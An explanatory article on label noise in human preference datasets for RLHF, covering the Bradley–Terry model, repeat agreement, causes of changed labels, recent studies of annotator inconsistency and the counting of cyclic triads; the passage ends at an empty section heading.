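# Reviewing and correcting past human judgements to reduce label noise in preference datasets

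## Preference labels, reward models and the kinds of labelling error

A preference dataset records people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers of large language models use these datasets to train their systems to give answers people prefer, through a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each entry is a preference label, which records which of two responses a person, called the annotator, chose. Annotators make mistakes, and the same annotator may choose differently when shown the same pair again. Label noise is the share of labels that differ from the answer the dataset's makers want to record. One way to reduce it is review, in which a person looks at an earlier comparison again and keeps or changes the label.

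### From one comparison to a reward model

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives two examples of comparisons an annotator might face. In the first, two commercial chatbots were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart, while the other rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's three-second memory. In the second, response A is the single word "Paris", and the annotator prefers response B, which adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower.

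*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) represents a stored comparison as four items: the prompt, the first response, the second response, and a number that is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. For the Paris comparison, the number is −1. This record doesn't show how sure the annotator was, though some interfaces collect that information. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models that has no midpoint, so annotators must favour one response. He adds that in practice almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label.

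A reward model is a neural network that learns from many such labels to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

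Suppose r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.6. The difference is 1.4 and exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, so the chance of choosing A is about 1/1.25, or 80%. If A is the better response, the other 20% of choices are wrong. The worked examples below also assume a 20% error rate, which was chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured. A difference of 3 would give A a 95% chance, and a difference of 0.2 would give it only 55%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference.

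Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network computes its scores from features of the text, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, so errors in the labels can affect its behaviour.

Reward models depend heavily on what they learn from other pairs, because there is little direct evidence about any one response. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot arena, where users' votes ranked 130 models over more than 1.7 million comparisons and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared once, with one other response. That gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the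 order of N log N. A mistaken preference label may therefore be the only direct evidence about its pair, while a mistaken arena vote is one of thousands about the same model. A second label of the same quality can double the evidence about a pair, but only if it is independent of the first.

Whether asking the same person again adds anything depends on where the randomness in the formula comes from. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and then reliably picks whichever response comes out higher, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 20% of wrong choices arises because annotators have different biases, and one annotator asked twice would give the same answer twice. The same paper notes that the formula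 also follows if the values are fixed and the randomness arises afresh in each comparison. In that case, asking one person several times would average out some of the noise. Distinguishing the two explanations requires repeated questions, since a dataset with one label per pair is consistent with both. When asked repeatedly, people contradict themselves often enough to rule out the purely fixed annotator.

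### Five reasons for a different answer

The simplest reason a later answer differs from the stored label is that the annotator made a slip. The annotator of the Paris pair might prefer B but press the button for A, or skip a line and miss that one response answers a different question. Her preference is clear, so a second look will nearly always correct the label.

A close call looks the same in the data but responds quite differently to review. In a close call, the annotator values the two responses almost equally, as many readers will value the two goldfish poems. Lambert gives another example, two near-identical completions that ChatGPT showed a user side by side, to illustrate how noisy preference data is. With a score difference of 0.2, the annotator would pick the better response 55 times in 100, so asking her again is little better than tossing a coin. If her second answer differs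 from her first, replacing the old label gains almost nothing. It is more useful to learn that the pair is close, and a tie would describe it better than either choice.

Annotators' standards also drift over weeks of work. Drift is a lasting change in how an annotator understands or applies the criteria. Someone who began by rewarding every extra detail may, after five hundred comparisons, come to see some of that detail as padding. Lambert counts drift during and after labelling among the ways real preferences violate the axioms that would justify a single score. Review can bring her old labels into line with her newer standard, but this improves them only if the newer standard is closer to what the dataset's makers want. An annotator who has grown tired and stopped checking facts would, on review, replace her careful early labels with worse ones.

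Systematic errors are the hardest for annotators to catch in their own labels, because they tend to repeat them. An annotator who favours longer answers will favour them again next month, and one who lacks the knowledge to notice a false claim in a fluent answer will miss it again. Agreement between an annotator's first and second labels is therefore no evidence that either is correct. The second label will differ only if the review is done differently, for example by another annotator, with a reference text, or with an instruction to ignore length. Lambert warns that biases of this kind pass directly from the data into the model, and that optimising hard against the reward model amplifies them.

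Finally, an annotator may have changed her mind. For example, she may have first chosen the more reassuring of two replies to a worried patient, but now prefer the blunter one because she has come to think that patients deserve to hear the odds. The old label accurately recorded her preference at the time, so it doesn't need correcting as a slip would. Whether to replace it depends on whether the dataset's makers want her past view or her present one.

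A reviewer cannot tell from a changed label alone which of these causes produced it. Drift and a change of mind are especially hard to distinguish, because both are lasting and the annotator may give reasons for either. Asking for a short explanation helps somewhat, though people can invent explanations after the fact.

### What review is for

Label noise is relative to an intended answer, and people who set up a review may intend different things. They may want each annotator to be consistent, which is measured by repeat agreement, or how often one person gives the same answer to the same comparison at two times. They may instead want labels to agree with an outside standard, such as an answer key, a test that code must pass, or the written labelling instructions. Or they may want the judgement that the annotator would endorse after reflection, given time, the relevant facts and the arguments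 on both sides.

An annotator's labels can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. In an invented example, an annotator labels 100 pairs of factual answers with a known key, and the longer answer is correct in exactly 50 of them. She judges each pair on its content, with a 20% chance of error that is independent from one judgement to the next, so about 80 of her labels are correct. If she labelled the set twice, she would repeat herself on about 68 pairs: 64 where she was right both times and 4 where she was wrong both times. If she then tired of weighing content during review and simply picked the longer answer, she would agree with herself on all 100 pairs, but only 50 of her labels would be correct. A project that tracked only repeat agreement would record an improvement from 68% to 100% and miss the fall in accuracy from 80% to 50%.

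Many comparisons have no answer key to check labels against. As Lambert puts it, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Labelling instructions can still serve as a standard, but an annotator may disagree with them. Suppose the instructions call for a reassuring tone with patients, and an annotator, after careful thought, still prefers the blunter reply. Her label is noise if the developer wants the instructions applied, but useful information if the developer wants to know what people value. Lambert leaves open whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether disagreement among them is noise or signal.

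Reflective endorsement is also the hardest of these aims to observe. An annotator who changes her label after hearing an argument may have changed her mind or may only have given in. Evidence that her new judgement is stable, such as her still holding it a month later without prompting, makes a change of mind more plausible but does not prove it.

### The procedure and its variants

A review begins when the people in charge of the dataset select comparisons to be labelled again, either at random or because something about them looks suspicious. An annotator sees the prompt and the two responses again and gives a new label. If it differs from the stored label, it may replace the old one, a third label may settle the disagreement, or the pair may be removed as too close to call, depending on the rule in use. The developer then retrains the reward model on the revised labels. Keeping the original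 labels beside the new ones is useful because it preserves a record of how often labels changed.

The reviewer may be the original annotator or somebody else. Sending the comparison back to the same person helps find slips and drift, and it is the only way to measure repeat agreement. A different person, with different habits, can catch a bias that the first annotator would repeat. However, this measures agreement between annotators, which is how often different people give the same answer to the same comparison, and a disagreement may only reflect a difference in taste. In that case, replacing the first person's label with the second person's changes whose preference the dataset records without making it more accurate.

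Reviewers who can see the earlier label spot slips quickly, because they only have to check it for mistakes. But the earlier label may also sway them, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it appears. Blind review, which hides the earlier label, removes this influence and brings the two labels closer to independent evidence. They are still not fully independent if the same person gives both, because that person's systematic errors affect both. Blind review also leads to more changed labels on close calls, and most of these changes don't correct an error.

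Reviewers can also check a group of related pairs together. If an annotator has preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three responses fits all her labels, yet each label looks reasonable when she sees it alone. Viewing the three comparisons together exposes the conflict but does not show which label to change, because reversing any one of them restores a consistent ranking. Group review also needs data that many projects do not have. Where each response appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues describe, no such cycle can arise, so someone must first collect the missing comparisons.

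### An early objection: rewards already given

The idea that a new judgement might call for changes to old ones came up in an online forum on AI alignment in 2019. That August, Richard Möhn put five research ideas to a vote there. One of them, number 21 in his 2020 list *Twenty-three AI alignment research project definitions*, concerned a training scheme in which two AI agents propose rival actions and are rewarded according to an overseer's comparison of the two. Möhn wanted to know whether an inconsistent overseer would stop the agents from settling on a good outcome quickly enough.

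A reader replied that if a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it is sensible to point out the contradiction and ask the person to resolve it rather than work around it. Möhn doubted that this would work in his setting, where agents learn from an overseer's rewards as they go. Later the agents propose something new, and the overseer's judgement of it contradicts earlier ones. The new judgement may reflect the true preference, in which case the earlier rewards should be revised. But the agents have already used those rewards to estimate what is worth doing, and undoing the effect would be hard. One could record every action and reward along with snapshots of the agents, rewind, and train again with corrected rewards. Möhn thought this would be far from straightforward given the size of models and the amount of training. He did not go on to test his argument, choosing instead to work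 on item 23 on the list, about the effects of overseer failure.

Preference labels stay on file after a reward model has learned from them, so a developer can correct an entry and train a new reward model without reconstructing anything. Correcting the file does not change a language model that has already learned from the old reward model. The developer has to train that language model again, either from a copy saved before it received the faulty rewards or with enough new training to displace what it learned from them.

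## How often people change their answer when asked again

Before correcting any labels, a developer needs some idea of how many are wrong. A dataset with no answer key and one label per pair doesn't show this, so researchers ask the same people to judge some of the comparisons again and count how often the answers match. Survey researchers used this method long before language models existed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time, as though many had no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that some preference labels have the same origin, since an annotator with no view about a pair still has to give an answer.

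### How to ask twice

An annotator who recognises a repeated pair may recall her earlier answer instead of judging again, so researchers mix repeats in with new comparisons, hide the earlier answer and let some time pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings and, where possible, a separate session. An experiment with web pages, described later, waited four weeks. Longer delays weaken the annotator's memory but give her standards more time to change. Measuring at two delays helps to explain the contradictions. If she contradicts herself as often after an hour as after two weeks, her errors probably arise independently each time. If she contradicts herself more often after the longer delay, either her standards have changed or she has forgotten more of her earlier answers.

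The second showing should also swap the left and right responses. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response would agree with herself every time if the layout stayed the same, and never if it were reversed. With random placement, she would agree with herself 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

Some matches happen by luck, and chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa:

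κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When an annotator picks each side half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36. Habits can raise chance agreement considerably. An annotator who picks the longer response 90% of the time, regardless of content, would give the same answer twice on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If she actually did so on 84% of pairs, her kappa would be only 0.11.

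Agreement between annotators is easier to collect than repeat agreement, since nobody has to come back, but it cannot replace it. Suppose that, of the two replies to a worried patient from the previous section, 80% of annotators firmly prefer the blunter one and 20% firmly prefer the reassuring one. Two annotators picked at random would agree 68% of the time, and each would repeat her own answer every time. Now suppose every annotator prefers the blunter reply but chooses wrongly 20% of the time. Two annotators would still agree 68% of the time, but so would one annotator asked twice. Agreement between annotators is the same in both cases, although only the second contains mistakes that review could correct.

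### From repeat agreement to an error rate

A short calculation connects repeat agreement to label noise. It is a worked example rather than a published result, and it assumes that each answer is wrong with the same probability e, independently of every other answer. An annotator is then right both times with probability (1 − e)² and wrong both times with probability e². With only two options, two wrong answers also match, so

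repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

With e at 20%, this gives the 68% of the previous section's example. About 32% of answers change, more than the 20% that are wrong, because an error on either occasion is enough to produce a change. To go from an observed agreement a back to the error rate, solve for e:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and e is 0.2. The equation also gives e = 0.8, but that is impossible if annotators are right more often than wrong.

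| Error rate of a single answer | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the lower half of the table, agreement falls by only eight points between an error rate of 30% and random guessing, so low repeat agreement gives a poor estimate of how noisy the labels are.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are unlikely to be equally common across pairs, since people rarely get the Paris comparison wrong but often waver between the goldfish poems. Suppose an annotator never errs on 36 pairs in 100 and tosses a coin on the other 64. On average, she would change her answer on 32 pairs, so her agreement would again be 68%, but 32% of her labels would be wrong rather than 20%. If errors are independent and nobody does worse than chance on any pair, 68% agreement is compatible with any average error rate from 20% to 32%.

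Independence matters more, because no such limits hold without it. An annotator who remembers some of her earlier answers will repeat the mistakes among them. If she recalled and repeated about 24% of her answers, whether or not they were right, and judged the rest afresh with a 30% error rate, she too would show 68% agreement. A systematic error, such as always picking the longer response, also makes her repeat mistakes, even if she remembers nothing. The formula estimates only the part of the error that varies from one occasion to the next.

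### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The largest of the recent experiments concerns moral choices rather than chatbot answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features of each patient, including the number of child dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. Of these comparisons, the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on, so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

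The results describe only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who return for a third session may be more conscientious than those who drop out. If so, the wider pool would be less consistent than these 404 people.

For each participant and each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues took the patient chosen at least half the time as the usual answer, and counted how often the participant departed from it. The average was between 6% and 20%. This share corresponds to e in the formula above, not to the rate at which two answers differ. Under the formula's assumptions, two answers by the same person would match about 89% of the time if the share is 6%, and about 68% of the time if it is 20%. Because the usual answer is whichever one the participant gave more often, someone tossing a coin would depart from it only about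 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten. A rate of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from random choice.

Participants changed their answers mostly on hard comparisons. They were most consistent on two of the six repeated comparisons, in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when two or four features favoured each patient. The researchers also estimated how hard each comparison was for each participant. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the participant's answers on the non-repeated comparisons, used it to score both patients, and treated a small difference in score as a sign of difficulty. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the participant's answers.

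Slower answers were also somewhat less stable, even after adjusting for difficulty. Fitted stability was about eight percentage points lower for a participant's slowest responses than for their fastest. This is evidence against rushing as the main reason people contradict themselves, though hard comparisons take longer and the difficulty score may not capture everything that makes them hard. People who weighed more features were also less consistent. Individuals tended to change their answers on the same comparisons that participants disagreed about, so disagreement between annotators can help identify which pairs to repeat, although it does not show how often a given person will change her answer.

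In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a model to each session's answers and checked how often the models from two sessions would make the same choices. The models agreed slightly less often when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Models fitted to 60 noisy answers would differ even if people's standards stayed the same, but noise alone would not be expected to make the difference grow with time. A plausible explanation is that people's standards drifted, though the drift seems to have been modest over these one or two weeks.

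Participants with the more consistent answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them. Another group, 153 people who were less stable on both measures, kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. They also answered faster than participants whose answers were unstable but whose weights stayed about the same. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from choices alone why a particular person changed, and they recommend asking for reasons.

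Unstable participants' answers were harder to predict. A small neural network, trained separately on each person's answers under the Bradley–Terry model, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, though that model did worse for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the answers used for testing are noisy too. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would still miss 20% of the answers from someone who departs from it 20% of the time and 6% from someone who departs from it 6% of the time, a gap of 14 points.

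The change over time is harder to explain by noise in the test answers. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session did worse the further ahead it had to predict. The trend was clear for three of the four training sessions and just short of statistical significance for the other. Constant noise would make predictions equally poor however far ahead the model had to predict. For a preference dataset built over months, this is a reason to spread repeated comparisons across the whole labelling period.

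Laypeople choosing between invented patients may behave differently from annotators comparing chatbot answers. The laypeople imagine higher stakes and see the eight features in a list, whereas annotators have to find the differences between two long texts themselves.

### Preferences between chatbot answers, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested repeat agreement on judgements much closer to ordinary preference data. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on a profile of the user and recent events in the user's life. Participants chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

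The ten participants preferred the same answer both times on 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. The formula gives the same figure for a 20% error rate, but this is a coincidence, and the sample is too small to rely on. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the uncertainty range would be about 57% to 79%, corresponding to error rates of 31% and 12% under the formula. The real uncertainty is wider because, with only ten participants, one erratic person could shift the total. If the answers appeared on the same sides both times, a habit of favouring one side would also have raised the agreement.

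The participant seemed more likely to repeat her choice when her first preference was strong. She preferred the same answer again on 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where she had first called it "much better", and on 17 of the 29 (59%) where she had called it "slightly better". This fits the kidney study and the general idea that people change their answers more often on close calls, but with so few pairs, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. If the gap is real, the common practice of reducing such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" discards useful information about which labels are unreliable.

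The tie option makes it harder to convert agreement into an error rate. An answer counts as repeated only if the participant preferred the same response both times, so a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" is a mismatch, just as a full reversal is. The study does not report how many of the 24 mismatches involved ties, but ties made up 18% of judgments in its main data. If they were as common on the second look, they would account for 13 or 14 of the mismatches. Setting those aside would raise agreement to about 83% and lower the implied error rate to about 9%.

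The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. It correctly predicted 72.8% of those labels, which they describe as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%. This comparison makes the model look closer to its limit than it is, because two noisy answers match less often than a noisy answer matches a correct one. Under the formula's assumptions, 73.9% agreement implies an error rate of about 15%, so a perfect model would match about 85% of single labels. Repeat agreement is useful for judging a reward model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it.

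### Ratings and the size of a change

Some projects ask people to rate each response on a scale rather than choose between two, and measured consistency then depends on how large a change counts as a different answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, had eight annotators rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses from 1 to 5. If a second rating within one point of the first counts as agreement on such a scale, someone rating at random, with all five values equally likely, would agree with her earlier rating 52% of the time. One-point changes can also reverse a preference. If an annotator first rates two responses 3 and 4, and later rates them 4 and 3, each rating has moved by only one point but the preferred response has changed.

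Judging similarity also differs from stating a preference. An annotator can rate how alike two texts are by pointing to shared facts or layout, but to say which she prefers, she must also decide how much each difference matters. Qiu and colleagues found that even similarity ratings depended on which aspect they asked about, with one pair receiving 3 out of 5 for meaning but only 1 for form. Consistent similarity ratings would therefore not show that the same people have consistent preferences.

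The form of a question can change the answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B when they compare the two directly, yet give B the higher value when they put a number on each. These people may be consistent within each format, so a developer who converts ratings into preference labels can get contradictions that repeating the same question would not reveal. An annotator can also have high repeat agreement on every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

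*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is the most careful recent study of ratings on a longer scale. In it, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one control, a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the participant's field. The participants did not know that the control would appear in both rounds. Because the control stayed the same, any change in its rating had to come from the rater or the circumstances.

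The two ratings of the control had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. An individual's rating had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could confidently rule out noise. Ratings of an idea's clarity were less repeatable than ratings of its originality. The weight participants gave each quality in their overall scores did not change detectably, so the inconsistency seems to come more from applying the criteria than from choosing them.

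The paper's evidence for a shared drift is weak, despite its title. The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the uncertainty range, from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, includes no change. The study shows that individuals rate the same idea differently from one month to the next, but not that scientists as a group became more generous.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to pick the ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the unchanged control had also risen, and after the researchers subtracted each participant's change on it, the estimate fell to −0.16, with a range from −0.77 to 0.45. That range still includes a gain of 0.29, so the experiment does not prove that the tuning failed, but without the control the higher scores would have looked like a success. People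 building a preference dataset can use repeated pairs in the same way, to check whether an apparent improvement in new responses is partly a change in the people judging them.

### When the repeated prompt is only similar

Most existing datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people rated replies from chatbots they were talking to. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, and counted a similar pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for it differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was 55% in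 a check that applied the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool.

PluriHarms compares each annotator's scores on prompts that are similar but not identical, and the differences between the prompts are large. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. One pair, for instance, asks how to win the trust of children online, with children under 12 in one version and teenagers in the other. An annotator who scores these 20 points apart may just be responding to the ages. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The widest gap came from an annotator who scored two requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Even here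 the wording may have mattered, because the group's average score differed by 15 points between the two versions, which suggests that many people thought one was worse.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues could narrow the search to 44 cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer given without any underlying preference. They placed 25 cases here, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?"
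- A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together on the spot, from whichever consideration comes to mind. The 14 cases include a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could look balanced on one day (87 points) and evasive on another (54).
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task rather than from any view about the reply. In one of the four cases, a chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and the annotator gave it 1 point on one occasion and 47 on the other, perhaps without reading it.
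- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, even if the view has not fully settled. Only one case fell into this group.

These proportions cannot describe preference labels in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent answers. They also sorted the cases by their own judgement of the content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes almost by definition. But PRISM's participants rated turns within whole conversations, and the same greeting may have seemed welcome in one and useless in another. The types are more helpful for showing what a developer might do about inconsistent answers. Asking for a second label is pointless if the annotator has no preference to report, while better instructions or a clearer screen might remove an artifact.

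In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure depends on a different measure of inconsistency, which uses neither repeats nor similar pairs. For each annotator, the researchers took the prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how widely her scores varied. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of her scores. A high ratio could mean that she has no settled view on the theme, but it could equally mean that the theme contains both mild and serious prompts and she can tell them apart.

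To test the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all annotators with panels drawn only from the half below the median ratio. That half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, which moves prompts near the middle of the scale above 50. In the paper's detailed account, 17 prompts changed verdict. When the researchers instead kept only the more variable half, 11 prompts changed, so a good part of the effect may come from changing the pool at all. The result shows that majority verdicts from small panels depend on who sits on them, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

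### Why so few datasets report it

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets had even less data on repeat judgements. In those datasets, the same person rarely judges the same response twice, so nobody can calculate repeat agreement afterwards, however large the dataset. A developer has to plan to collect repeat judgements while the annotators are still at work.

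Repeating items costs little. In the paper's example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The paper also suggests a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is too few to judge anyone individually. If an annotator's true repeat agreement were 68%, the observed figure over 20 independent repeats could easily fall anywhere between 48% and 88%. Pooling the 500 repeats from all five annotators would narrow the range to about 64–72%, which is enough to estimate the group's consistency but not to identify which labels are wrong.

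## Intransitive preferences: counting cycles and explaining them

An annotator's labels can contradict one another even if she never judges the same pair twice. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, her three labels form a cyclic triad, and preferences are intransitive if they contain at least one such cycle. A computer can search existing labels for cycles, which may reveal errors without bringing annotators back. But cycles can also come from a deliberate way of choosing, or from pooling the labels of people who disagree, and many errors produce no cycle.

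### Counting cyclic triads

The standard count dates from 1940, when Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith wanted to measure how reliable a judge was. Suppose one annotator compares every pair among n responses, without ties, and response i wins a_i of its comparisons. The number of cyclic triads is

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½Σa_i²

The formula works because every triad without a cycle contains exactly one response that beats the other two. A response with a_i wins does this in a_i(a_i − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of responses it beats. Adding these up over all responses gives the number of triads without a cycle, and subtracting that from the total number of triads gives d. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) writes the count in this algebraically equivalent form.

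Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence, ζ, compares d with the largest number of cycles possible:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max

Here d_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A ζ of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible.

In an invented example, an annotator truly ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E. She labels nine of the ten pairs correctly but mistakenly chooses E over A. The responses then have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, whose squares add up to 24, so d = 15 − 12 = 3. Five responses can form at most 5 cyclic triads, so ζ is 0.4. Tossing a coin for every pair would give a higher ζ on average. Two of the eight possible outcomes for a triad are cycles, so the ten triads would contain 2.5 cycles on average, for a ζ of 0.5.

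If the annotator had instead slipped on A and B, the wins would be 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0, with no cycles and a ζ of 1. Either way, one label is wrong. Reversing one pair in a perfect ranking creates as many cycles as there are responses ranked between the two. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a person who, with one exception, prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101. If she prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, but if she prefers 0 to 101, there are 100. They conclude that the number of cycles is a poor measure of how close someone is to being transitive.

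The coefficient also depends on the number of responses. An annotator who chose by coin toss would have an average ζ of 0.75 with three responses and 0.5 with five, and the average approaches 0 as the number grows. Two annotators' coefficients are therefore comparable only if they judged the same number of responses.

### Transitivity when choices vary

Because people's answers vary, researchers also define transitivity for probabilities. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if an annotator chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C at least half the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, she must in the same case choose A over C at least as often as she makes the more frequent of the other two choices.

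Suppose an annotator chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity allows any figure from 50% upwards for A over C, and strong stochastic transitivity allows any figure from 80% upwards. The Bradley–Terry model allows only one figure, about 94%. In that model, an 80% chance corresponds to a score difference of about 1.39, and the two differences add up to put A about 2.77 points ahead of C.

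Bradley–Terry always satisfies both conditions. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) points out that the same is true of any model in which the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their scores. A reward model of this kind can fit an annotator who makes errors, including the occasional cycle, but it can't fit one who usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

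### How often errors alone make a cycle

A short worked example, which is not a published result, shows how label noise can produce cycles. Suppose an annotator has a true ranking of three responses, A, B and C, and gives three labels, one for each pair. Each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The table lists the possible outcomes, and its last column uses the running example of a 20% error rate.

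| Wrong labels | Result | Probability | At e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cycle | (1 − e)³ | 51.2% |
| A–C only | Cycle | e(1 − e)² | 12.8% |
| A–B only, or B–C only | No cycle | 2e(1 − e)² | 25.6% |
| A–B and B–C | Cycle | e²(1 − e) | 3.2% |
| A–C and one other | No cycle | 2e²(1 − e) | 6.4% |
| All three | No cycle | e³ | 0.8% |

Adding the two rows with cycles gives

chance of a cycle = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

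At 20% this is 16%, exactly half the 32% of answers that would change if she judged the same pairs again.

This gives a rough test for real intransitivity. If annotators change 32% of their answers on a second look and 16% of their triads are cyclic, independent errors are enough to explain the cycles. If 30% of the triads are cyclic, there must be some other cause as well, because even tossing a coin for every choice would make only 25% of them cyclic.

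The test assumes that the three comparisons within a triad have equal error rates. Triads can differ in difficulty, because the cycle rate and the rate of changed answers rise and fall together. But within a triad, A and C are furthest apart in value, so their comparison is usually the easiest. In the Bradley–Terry example above, the annotator errs on 20% of A–B and B–C comparisons but only about 6% of A–C comparisons. Errors would produce cycles in about 7.5% of triads, while half the average rate of changed answers is 12.5%. A researcher who used 12.5% as the benchmark could overlook real cycles.

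Unequal error rates can also make an annotator's preferences look cyclic when they aren't. If A and C are written so differently that she errs on 20% of comparisons between them, but she never errs on the other two pairs, 20% of triads will be cyclic, while half the average rate of changed answers will be only about 5%.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, avoided this problem by letting each choice have its own error rate, which they estimated from how often people reversed that choice when they saw it again. They also allowed people to have different preference patterns, including intransitive ones. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the data were compatible with everyone being transitive.

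Repeating the judgements distinguishes cyclic preferences from label errors much better than counting cycles once. Suppose again that every label has an independent 20% chance of error. If a transitive annotator produces a cycle and then judges the three pairs again, she will produce the same cycle about 11% of the time. An annotator whose preferences really are cyclic will repeat it about 50% of the time.

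### What a cycle reveals about the labels in it

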